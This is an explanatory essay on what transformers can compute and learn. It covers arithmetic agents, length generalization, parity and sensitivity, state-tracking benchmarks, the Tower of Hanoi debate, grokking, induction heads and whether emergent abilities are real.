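
Qiao and colleagues tested Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air, three openly available models from 2024 and 2025, on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In one condition, a model received the whole expression and had to reason to the answer in a single response. In the other, the model worked as an agent that repeatedly chose the next operator, used a tool to fetch the numbers on either side, calculated the result and used another tool to write it back. For example, 15/5 + 19/3 first became 3 +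 19/3, and the agent eventually reached 28/3. The tools did no arithmetic and corrected no mistakes.

On expressions with 30 operators, the agents' accuracy was 23 percentage points higher for Llama, 18 for Qwen and 35 for GLM. On short expressions, the agents sometimes did no better or did worse, because each extra call is another chance for a mistake. The table shows GLM's results for all lengths.

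| | Single response | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 83.4% |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Invalid or unfinished answers | 11 | 90 |

These results show that splitting up a calculation and storing the intermediate results helps, but they do not confirm the theorems. An expression with 30 operators is far too short for the proofs to apply. The agent could also write much more, because a single response was limited to 1,024 tokens, while 60 calls of up to 512 tokens allowed about 30,000. Only 11 of GLM's 352 wrong answers were invalid or unfinished, so running out of room was not the main direct cause of its errors. Still, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of memory from the benefit of more computation.

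### Why universality is a poor test of general intelligence

Real language models became computationally universal some time ago. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans connected one to an outside memory and tested whether it could carry out each basic operation of a universal machine, without changing the model's weights. Cui and colleagues describe this as experimental evidence, not a proof. A developer can make a model universal by giving it a loop and a file to write in, and can reverse the change by removing them.

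This adds to the case against using Turing-completeness as the threshold for general intelligence, since even a lookup table with search and replacement tools is Turing-complete. Hassabis's description of AI models as approximate Turing machines fits an agent with a large memory much better than it fits a single pass.

The theorems support the idea that computing systems can differ in kind. Circuits of fixed depth cannot compute majority without majority gates, unless the number of gates grows faster than any polynomial, and no summary of fixed size can replace a memory that grows. But these limits depend on different resources, so a model can overcome one and not another, and what it can compute expands in many small stages as it is allowed to write more. If a single line separates narrow from general intelligence, it must concern how a system uses its loop and memory, since both are so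 easy to provide.

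## What do transformers learn to compute in practice?

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, so it can miss a solution that exists. Small improvements may never lead to that solution, or the model may learn a different rule that gives the same answers on every training example. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 seem to continue with 10, but the formula 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also produces those four numbers, followed by 34.

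Researchers test length generalization, meaning success on inputs longer than any in training, to find out which rule a model has learned. A model that has only learned what to do at each of the first 40 positions has no rule for the 41st, whereas a child who has learned to add can add numbers longer than those in the textbook.

### Fifteen tasks and five designs

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. They compared transformers with recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state of fixed size. Some of the recurrent networks also had a stack, where only the top item is accessible, or a tape like a Turing machine's.

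All the networks were trained on inputs of up to 40 symbols and then tested on inputs of 41 to 500. A design passed a task if its best network got at least 90 percent of the output right.

| Design | Tasks passed, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 2 |
| Simple recurrent network | 4 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network that can also count | 5 |
| Recurrent network with a stack | 7 |
| Recurrent network with a tape | 11 |

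The transformers passed on sorting and on a task that amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols match. They scored 52 percent on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Guessing gives 50 percent on that task, and all four recurrent designs scored 100 percent.

Delétang and colleagues suspected that transformers failed on longer inputs because the signals that mark each token's position take new values beyond the training length. The first layer's activity was similar at 40 and 50 symbols but completely different at 150. More training data did not help. They concluded that training can "practically render the model non-universal" even if its design is universal in theory.

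The experiment has two important limits. The networks had to answer without reading back anything they had written, so they had no chain of thought. Also, the failed search does not prove that there was nothing to find.

### Why parity is hard to find

David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes parity, but they could not get training to reach the same solution. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain why, using a quantity called average sensitivity. A function's average sensitivity is the number of bits in an n-bit string that would change the function's output if flipped one at a time, averaged over all such strings.

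| Question about the string | Average sensitivity for 101 bits | For 10,001 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s even? | 101 | 10,001 |
| Are most of the bits 1? | about 8 | about 80 |
| Is the first bit 1? | 1 | 1 |

Flipping any single bit in a string changes the parity, but it changes the majority only if the other bits are evenly split, which is rare in a long string.

Because one bit in a long input gets so little of the attention, a network that computes parity must magnify the bit's influence until it decides the answer, but this also magnifies any small error in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that if the answers are coded as +1 and −1, a tiny random change to the weights alters the output on very long inputs by an expected squared amount of at least roughly

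average sensitivity / n

provided the network is wide enough. For parity this is 1, the same error as always answering 0, which carries no information. For majority it shrinks toward zero as n grows.

Correct settings for parity therefore occupy a small region among all possible settings, and that region shrinks as inputs get longer. Training can still find it for short strings. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The transformers that learned parity became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer, while those trained on the other functions barely changed. A network whose setting is almost right can succeed at 30 bits but fail on much longer strings.

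The theorem describes the region around a solution but not how training reaches it. It also covers only transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input, whereas positions in a language model cannot attend to later tokens.

### Which rules extend to longer inputs

Transformers can apply some rules to longer sequences than they were trained on. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained models to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers, and the models counted almost perfectly in sequences of 100. Models that learned to copy up to 40 symbols could copy 50, but only if no symbol appeared twice.

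A transformer can copy "a c d b" by finding in the input the symbol it has just written, then writing the next one. This doesn't work for "a a b a b", where an "a" can be followed by either "a" or "b", so the model has to keep track of its exact place.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to extend a rule if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can apply the rule at every length.
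2. The rule has a short program in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line needs at most one transformer layer. The language has no loops and allows only simple operations on positions, such as moving to the next one.
3. The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it and then fails on longer inputs.

The third condition explains why the counting models learned nothing general when all their training sequences had the same length. Addition shows how much the other two matter. In the usual format, a model writes the leftmost digit of the answer first, but that digit may depend on a carry from the far right. The researchers labeled digits in the same place with the same letter and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 became "a5 b4 + a3 b7" and the model wrote "b1 a9". Most models trained on more than 40 digits then solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible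 carries. None did with the answer in the usual order until the researchers added many more long carries to the training data.

A conjecture of this kind can be hard to apply because the shortest program for a task may be unknown. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a more exact version for an idealized learner. For each length n, this learner picks nearly the simplest transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length n/2. If the rule can be written in a language similar to RASP-L, the learner has only a finite number of simple algorithms to choose from. Each wrong one eventually makes a mistake and is ruled out, so beyond some length only correct ones are left.

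They also proved that some tasks are outside this class. In a transformer of this kind, the first half of an input of length n can affect the second half only through a number of bits proportional to log n. Copying 1,000 arbitrary bits requires passing on all 1,000, but log₂ 1,000 is only about 10.

The theory predicted the experimental results well. The researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. On a set of 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks, the models succeeded at the 13 for which the researchers had found a suitable program and failed at the four for which they had proved that none exists. One of the failures was deciding whether the last letter other than "e" is "b", which is easy for people.

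However, real training does not search for the simplest transformer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program is better evidence of what a transformer can express than of what it will learn, because a large network with random weights tends to mix many computations together. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives two tasks that earlier theory does not distinguish: recognizing strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and recognizing strings built from "ab" and "aabb". Transformers generalize to longer strings far better on one task than on the other.

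### Writing down the steps

Parity becomes much easier if the model can write out intermediate steps. Zhou and colleagues trained models to track whether the number of 1s so far was even (+) or odd (−). For 00110, with the bits labeled a to e, the model would write "+ c − d +", where c and d are the 1s. Some models trained on strings of up to 30 bits solved every 50-bit test problem, as did all the models trained on up to 40 bits. Without the written steps, models did no better than chance on strings five bits longer than those in training. Hahn and Rofin can explain the difference, because each new sign depends only on the previous sign and one more bit, however long the string is.

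Writing out intermediate steps does not always help a transformer. Zhou and colleagues had models name the most common symbol in a list, and the models did worse on longer lists when they wrote out intermediate work first than when they answered directly. The steps seemed natural to people but were harder for a transformer than the original task.

These experiments show that training can find a good step-by-step method, but not that it must. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, a different team from the one behind the formal framework, proved that it does in a simplified setting. Their model reads a list of operations and writes down the new state after each one. Two examples show the range of their results:

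- **A dial.** Each operation turns a dial with six positions by some number of clicks. Only one turn leads from any given position to any other.
- **Five cups.** This is the earlier cup puzzle, except that one operation can rearrange all five cups at once. Many rearrangements move the ball from, say, position 1 to position 3.

For tasks like the dial, a model trained on problems of one and two steps can solve problems of up to roughly d^c steps, where d is the vocabulary size and c is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. If c were 0.5, a vocabulary of 10,000 would allow about 100 steps. For tasks like the cups, the model can only solve problems longer than its training problems by a constant factor, such as two. But it can then train on its own answers to those longer problems and repeat the process.

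The researchers attribute this to attention, which the model must use at each step to find the right operation in the list. With the cups, a wrong operation often moves the ball to the right place by chance, so training does not teach the model to ignore it, and these distractions add up in a longer list. This explanation may be incomplete, because in the experiments a randomly chosen operation gave the right result about as often for the dial (one time in six) as for the cups (one in five).

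In those experiments, models trained on five steps solved dial problems of up to 160 steps almost perfectly but did much worse on the cup problems. After training on their own answers at 10, 20 and 40 steps, they reached 160 steps on the cup problems too. The models had therefore learned a step-by-step solution to a problem that, when long enough, is probably beyond a single pass.

The proof requires strong assumptions:

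- The transformer has a single layer and no information about position.
- The vocabulary grows without limit, and no variable name appears twice in a chain.
- The initial training data gives the correct result of every earlier step.
- Training teaches the model to apply single operations, then freezes that part and adjusts attention.
- Only two of the 25 blocks of numbers that control attention can change.

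Commercial language models meet none of these conditions exactly. The result shows that training can produce step-by-step reasoning that extends to longer problems, but it doesn't predict how long a problem a particular commercial model can solve.

### Keeping track of changes in 2026

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a test with four levels of difficulty that measures how well models follow variables through a long series of changes. The researchers trained small transformers and small Gated DeltaNets, a recent type of recurrent network, on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000.

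| What happens to a variable | Transformers | Recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| It gets one value and keeps it | Learned it, but failed on much longer inputs | Perfect at all lengths |
| A new value replaces the old one | Learned it, but failed on much longer inputs | Perfect at all lengths |
| Its new value depends on the old one, as in x = x + 5 | Failed on longer inputs | Perfect at all lengths |
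| It swaps values with another variable | Did not fully learn even the training lengths | Learned it, but extended it only partly |

The top row clearly shows the gap between expressivity and learnability, since theorems show that a transformer can solve this level at every length. In the third row, the theoretical limits had been too strict. An earlier theorem implied that some of these recurrent networks could not even compute parity, but it assumed exact arithmetic. The new paper proves that rounding can make a closely related task possible.

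The researchers also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, asking each model to write out the final values. All did well on the two easier levels but fell to chance on the two harder ones somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Ordinary programs often involve the harder kinds of change, so this weakness could make models worse at predicting what a long program will do without running it.

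Format also made a large difference. Some small language models were nearly perfect on the easiest level when a problem followed the format of a familiar benchmark, but close to chance when the same problem described cells in a spreadsheet. Notation affects people too, and most find it harder to multiply with Roman numerals, but few would lose track of a value that never changes.

Other work from 2026 suggests that increasing model size alone does not solve the problem. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) finds that transformers learn to track changes fairly efficiently in inputs of one fixed length but need far more data to cover several lengths, which suggests that they do not simply learn one step and reuse it. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that running the same layers repeatedly helps a model handle longer inputs if the format is suitable,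 while making an ordinary transformer larger helps much less. Even with repeated layers, performance fell close to chance on much longer inputs.

### The Apple puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, reported a similar pattern in language models that write long chains of thought. The researchers tested the models on puzzles whose difficulty can be raised in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

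The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. They also wrote less on the puzzles they could not solve, and giving them the algorithm did not help. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic weakness in carrying out logical steps.

Critics blamed the test. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that models can write a short program that solves the puzzle, but often cut a long list of moves short, sometimes explaining that they want to keep the answer from getting too long. Some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes, so models cannot fairly lose points for failing to solve them.

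Token limits explain little of this failure, however. By the *Comment*'s own estimate, each move takes about ten tokens, so solving the puzzle with eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, yet most models had already failed by eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and no model reached the limit.

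Rare errors could explain much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time, and one mistake spoils the solution, it will solve 73 percent of puzzles with five disks, 28 percent with seven and 0.6 percent with nine. Its accuracy on each move is the same at every size, so a collapse in the number of puzzles solved need not mark a limit on what it can understand.

That explanation doesn't work for River Crossing. The Apple researchers replied that most models failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 moves. At 99 percent accuracy per move, a model would solve it about 90 percent of the time. These failures are better evidence of a real weakness in 2025 models than anything in the Tower of Hanoi results.

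Newer models show the same pattern. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. It reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply once a solution requires more steps than a model can keep track of.

With tools, a model can write a program instead of working through every step itself. A program for the Tower of Hanoi needs only three instructions: move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, then move the others on top of it. The program applies the same instructions to each smaller stack. A model that can write and run this program can produce all 32,767 moves for 15 disks without tracking any of them. For River Crossing with three pairs, a program can check all 128 ways to place six people and a boat on two banks. StateBench's swaps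 also take only a few lines of code.

### One line or a widening range?

Each improvement helps transformers with particular tasks. Running totals make parity learnable, reversed digits help with addition, and longer carries in the training data help with addition in the usual order. A program makes long puzzles easy, but it doesn't help a model that has misunderstood the rules. If transformers became general by crossing a single threshold, we would expect them to improve on many of these tasks together. Instead, they seem to learn a range of tasks that widens with better data, formats and tools.

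Someone who believes in a threshold can reply that all these models are below it. Most of the experiments used small networks trained on a single task, and Deutsch and Ruthenis would both expect such networks to have narrow skills with uneven limits. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that transformers are already general than against the existence of a threshold.

These results also suggest looking for a threshold in the ability to find a good notation. In the experiments on parity and addition, people chose the notation that made the task learnable. A general intelligence should be able to find one itself, as people did when they invented place value. Today's models choose what to write in their chains of thought, and they can choose to write a program. But the program for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so a model that writes it may only be reproducing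 it. An unfamiliar puzzle that required the model to invent both the notation and the method would be a better test.

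## Do new abilities appear suddenly in neural networks?

Researchers can look for the point at which an ability appears by saving copies of a network while it trains, or by building a series of larger and larger networks. They have found sudden jumps both within single training runs and between models of different sizes. Such a jump would support the threshold view most strongly if the network's internal workings changed as abruptly as its test score, and if the change helped with many kinds of problems at once.

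### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in blanks in arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0. Here 3 divided by 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. The transformer received each number as an unrelated symbol, with nothing in the data to indicate that 4 comes after 3.

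The researchers trained a transformer on half of this table and tested it on the other half. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the test half, it made almost no progress until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. A network that has memorized its training examples usually gains little from more training, so the late improvement, which the researchers named grokking, was a surprise.

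The change was less abrupt than it looks on the published graph, which has a logarithmic time axis where the stretch from 100,000 steps to a million is as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. On an ordinary axis, the rise would take up most of the graph. The researchers also chose settings for this run to show how late the improvement can come. In particular, they left out weight decay, which steadily shrinks any weights the network does not need. In other runs, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data as those trained with most of the other changes they tried.

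The delay also depended heavily on how much of the table the network was trained on. With plenty of examples, accuracy on the training and test entries rose more or less together. In a table of ways to rearrange five items, when the network trained on only 25 to 30 percent of the entries, removing one percentage point lengthened the wait by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. The network never learned some tables within the allotted training, including the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when it trained on 95 percent of the entries.

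### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a network between memorizing its training examples and solving new ones. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorized these, and could solve the rest after about 10,000 passes through the data. They then examined its weights to find out how it was adding.

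The network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a dial. Take 55 + 71, an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). The ordinary sum is 126, which leaves 13 after subtracting 113. If 113 numbers sit evenly around a dial, neighbors are 3.19 degrees apart, and the calculation goes like this:

1. Turn 55 into an angle of 175.2 degrees and 71 into 226.2 degrees.
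2. Add the angles to get 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees.
3. Find the number at 41.4 degrees, which is 13.

On a single dial, 12 and 14 are so close to 13 that a small error could change the answer. The network therefore used five dials that turn at different speeds, going around 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as the numbers run from 0 to 112. It stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, combined them with the trigonometric identities taught in school, and gave each possible answer c a score of roughly

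score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and the sum runs over the five speeds k. For the right answer, every cosine is 1 and the score is 5. If the dials all count equally, an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's calculations. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five speeds and improved slightly when they removed everything at other speeds.

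Once they knew the method, they could measure how much of it each saved copy contained. They used two versions of the loss, which measures how far a network's predictions are from the right answers. The restricted loss is calculated using only the five speeds, so it falls as the dials improve. The excluded loss is calculated on the training sums without those speeds, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the dials.

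| Stage | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network memorizes the training sums | Stays high | Falls | Low |
| The dials form | Starts to fall | Rises | Still low |
| Weight decay removes the memorized answers | Keeps falling | Levels off | Jumps to nearly 100% |

So the dials formed gradually over a long period in which the test score hardly moved, and the score jumped only after they were in place. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorized answers, which act as noise, so the general method raises the score only when it is strong enough to compete with them. This fits part of Ruthenis's account, in which older habits may override a new general mechanism for a while. But he expects a system either to have the mechanism or to lack it, and these dials existed in every degree from faint to complete.

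Nobody could have used these measures to predict the jump in that run, because the researchers had to study the finished network to find out which speeds mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes that researchers usually obtain such measures this way. It also describes a later explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorizing mechanism competes with a general one that is more efficient under weight decay. Their theory predicted that a network could lose its general method if it kept training on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this.

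Grokking also occurs outside transformers and arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks that learned from images, text and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic, mainly by changing the size of the networks' weights at the start of training. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. Since such a simple model can grok, this kind of sudden improvement is not evidence that a system is acquiring general intelligence.

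Language models learn under different conditions, because their training text is too large to memorize in full and they see much of it only once. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for a similar delay by separating test sentences whose key phrases appeared in the training text from those whose key phrases did not. It tracks how small models, with 35 to 130 million weights, progress from handling the familiar phrases correctly to handling the unfamiliar ones. It tests five points of grammar separately, because a model may generalize them at different times.

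### Induction heads

A more important jump occurs early in the training of ordinary language models. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, and each head separately computes which earlier tokens to draw on. Some heads become induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a story mentions Zorbel Quint and "Zorbel" later appears again, an induction head makes "Quint" the likely next word, even if neither name was in the training data.

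This takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token just before it, so "Quint" carries the mark "after Zorbel".
2. When "Zorbel" occurs again, a head in a later layer looks for a token with the mark "after Zorbel", finds "Quint" and copies it.

Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how induction heads form in 34 transformers. According to Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, all the models with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The change increased how much better they predicted words late in a text than words near the start. Before it, they gave the right word less than 1.16 times as much probability late in a text as early on (a difference of less than 0.15 nats, a unit of logarithmic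 probability). Afterward, they gave it about 1.5 times as much (about 0.4 nats).

Nothing in the training schedule changed at that point, and some of the small models went through the same change when the researchers trained them on different text. Olsson and colleagues also compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book before and after the change. When a word reappeared, the model had become better at predicting the next word if it was the same as before, and worse if it was different, as one would expect if the model had just learned to copy.

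Later studies have reproduced the jump in simpler settings. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer had to label an item by finding the matching example in its input. It first learned to guess between the two labels it could see, then its accuracy rose quite suddenly to 99.99 percent as its induction heads formed. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that the time an induction head takes to form in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long. The timing of a sudden change can therefore be predictable, at least when the task is simple enough to analyze.

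### Other jumps during training

Sudden gains within a training run date back to the original GPT in 2018. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) reports that at some point during its month of training, the model became much better at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced several such gains to their cause in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models with copies saved throughout training, and examined ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. In one task, the text counts from 1 to 9, starts again and stops at 8, and the model has to continue with 9. A model would give the right answer almost no probability for much of its training, and then the probability would jump to a high value between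 one saved copy and the next.

The timing was partly luck. Runs that differed only in their random starting weights learned the task at very different times, and some of the smallest models never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded.

To find out what had changed, the researchers took the copy from just before a jump and made some of its heads attend to the same tokens as they did in the copy from just after the jump. Changing up to 16 heads was enough to recover most of the new ability. The earlier copy could already do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right tokens.

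The researchers then built an artificial task in which each of 16 output bits depends on three particular input bits. A small transformer learned it in a series of sudden steps, roughly one for each output bit. When they nudged its attention toward the correct input bits, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. The three useful bits among 16 are hard to find by small adjustments because attending to only one or two of them doesn't help the network find the answer. But the jumps in language models may be a little less abrupt than they appear, since most of the saved copies are 1,000 training steps apart.

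Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a jump in the quality of a model's writing. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to produce Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random starts. The loss fell smoothly throughout. But partway through training, the average length of the real words the model wrote rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, while the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed. For example, the model first wrote "you" as "y", then as "yo", and then in full.

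Hong and Hong argue that this was a true reorganization because several continuous measures changed together. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the measures depend on whether whole words are correct, and a word is correct only if every letter is. If the model's accuracy on single letters rises smoothly, its accuracy on whole words rises more steeply, and it gets longer words right last. The fastest growth in the model's correct vocabulary also lasted about 150 of the run's 600 training steps.

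### Abilities that appear in larger models

A long dispute about model size centers on the same problem. As developers make language models larger and train them on more data, the loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues pointed out that many individual skills do not follow such a curve. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

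Three-digit addition was a typical example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies of 1 percent for a model with 6 billion weights, 8 percent for one with 13 billion and 80 percent for one with 175 billion. Language models mastered such sums years ago, but this pattern still matters because any future ability might appear in the same way.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that researchers often create the jump by their choice of score. If a test accepts only a perfect answer, one wrong token fails the model, just as one wrong move spoils a Tower of Hanoi solution. A model that gets each of ten tokens right with probability p, independently of the others, scores p¹⁰ on such a test, which can rise sharply even when p improves steadily.

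| Chance that each token is right | Average number of tokens right, out of 10 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Nothing special happens above 0.8, but someone who saw only the last column might think that models gain the ability somewhere in that range.

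The addition results look much less dramatic in this light. If an answer has three digits and the model is equally likely to get each one right, accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 percent on whole answers correspond to 22, 43 and 93 percent per digit. The middle model is about twice the size of the smallest, and the largest is about 13 times the size of the middle one, so accuracy per digit rose by about 20 points with the first doubling in size and by an average of about 13 points with each doubling after that. The calculation is rough because errors in neighboring digits are not really independent, but it shows no sudden jump. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct sums, larger models got more of the digits right, gradually and predictably.

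### Which score is the right one?

An all-or-nothing score may still be the one that matters in use. For example, a computer program with one wrong character may not run at all. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about many practical and policy questions. A user who needs perfect ten-token answers would find a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.8 nearly useless and one at 0.99 very good. So even when the metric argument shows that no new mechanism appeared, the change in usefulness is just as sudden.

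Smooth scores can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) gives an example using multiple-choice questions and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. With four options, a model that ignores the question and is always certain of option A gets an average score of 1.5, while one that ignores the question and gives every option 25 percent gets 0.75. Lower is better, so the score has improved by half, even though the second model is no better at picking out the right answer. A steady improvement of this sort could hide the point at which models start to tell right answers from wrong ones.

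Some benchmarks still show a jump under a different scoring method. Snell and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. On both, the probability stayed flat and then rose. The researchers plotted it against each model's loss, which measures its error in predicting its training text, rather than against its size. A small model trained for a long time and a larger one trained for less time tend to do equally well on a task if their losses are equal. Plotted this way, a new ability appears at a certain loss, which models of several sizes can reach.

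A few jumps come from hard limits. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a counterexample to the mirage argument. It is a good counterexample, but harder versions of the task require more layers. Adding layers therefore lets a transformer solve harder versions in steps, much as a longer chain of thought takes it through a series of levels of computing power.

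### Identical runs with different results

Most graphs of ability against size show one model at each size, because large models are too expensive to train twice. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times to see what such graphs leave out. As in the earlier experiments, the models did addition with labeled digits and a reversed answer. They trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

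The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, some runs handled the longer sums well and others mostly failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the proportion of successful runs rose gradually.

This can produce a false threshold. Suppose the chance that a model learns an ability is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent at four increasing sizes. If someone trains one model of each size, the most likely pattern is two failures followed by two successes. They would naturally conclude that the ability requires a model of at least the third size, even though one in five models of the smallest size learns it.

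Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously, and the runs still divided into successes and failures, so a given model really had either learned the method or not. They also found a true threshold, since no model with only one or two layers succeeded, while some with three layers did very well. Most runs succeed only at a much larger size, so a graph with one model per size would show the threshold in the wrong place.

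The researchers then tested language models from the Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights 80 times, and continued training each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the data, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10 percent, the copies split into two groups. Above 20 percent, they all scored at least around 25 percent, which is chance level for questions with four options.

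A model that scores below chance is not producing valid choices, so most of this jump came from learning to answer in the required form. Once a model learns that form, its scores can rise in history, law and biology together, which would look like a broad advance in intelligence to someone who saw only the scores.

### Predicting a jump

If an ability is absent from every existing model, there is no curve to extend. Snell and colleagues found a partial way around this by fine-tuning, which means giving a model some extra training on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model begins to succeed when it is weaker overall than an ordinary model would need to be, and more examples shift this point further. Their method has three steps:

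1. Take saved copies of a small model, all of which score at about chance, and fine-tune them on different amounts of data.
2. For each amount, find how low a copy's original loss must be before fine-tuning takes it above chance.
3. Extend the trend down to the handful of examples that people normally put in a prompt.

The formula behind this is

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss on its original training text, B is the score at chance, and A is how fast the score rises once it starts to. E is the loss at which the ability appears. It depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D as E = C + k · (log D)^r, where C, k and r are constants that the researchers fit to their results.

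They made their predictions from copies of a model with 3 billion weights and checked them against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. The table shows how much more computing power the first successful models needed than the strongest model used for the prediction.

| Test | Lead, as a multiple of computing power |
|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 |
| GSM8K, mathematics problems for schoolchildren | 3.9 |
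| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 |

This was a real but modest advance. If a developer trains its next model with ten times the computing power of the last, a method that predicts four times ahead covers only part of the step. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's predictions for tasks that small models already solve occasionally, which worked across a factor of 1,000 in computing power. They also applied their method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems that the LLaMA 2 models could barely solve. They predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion.

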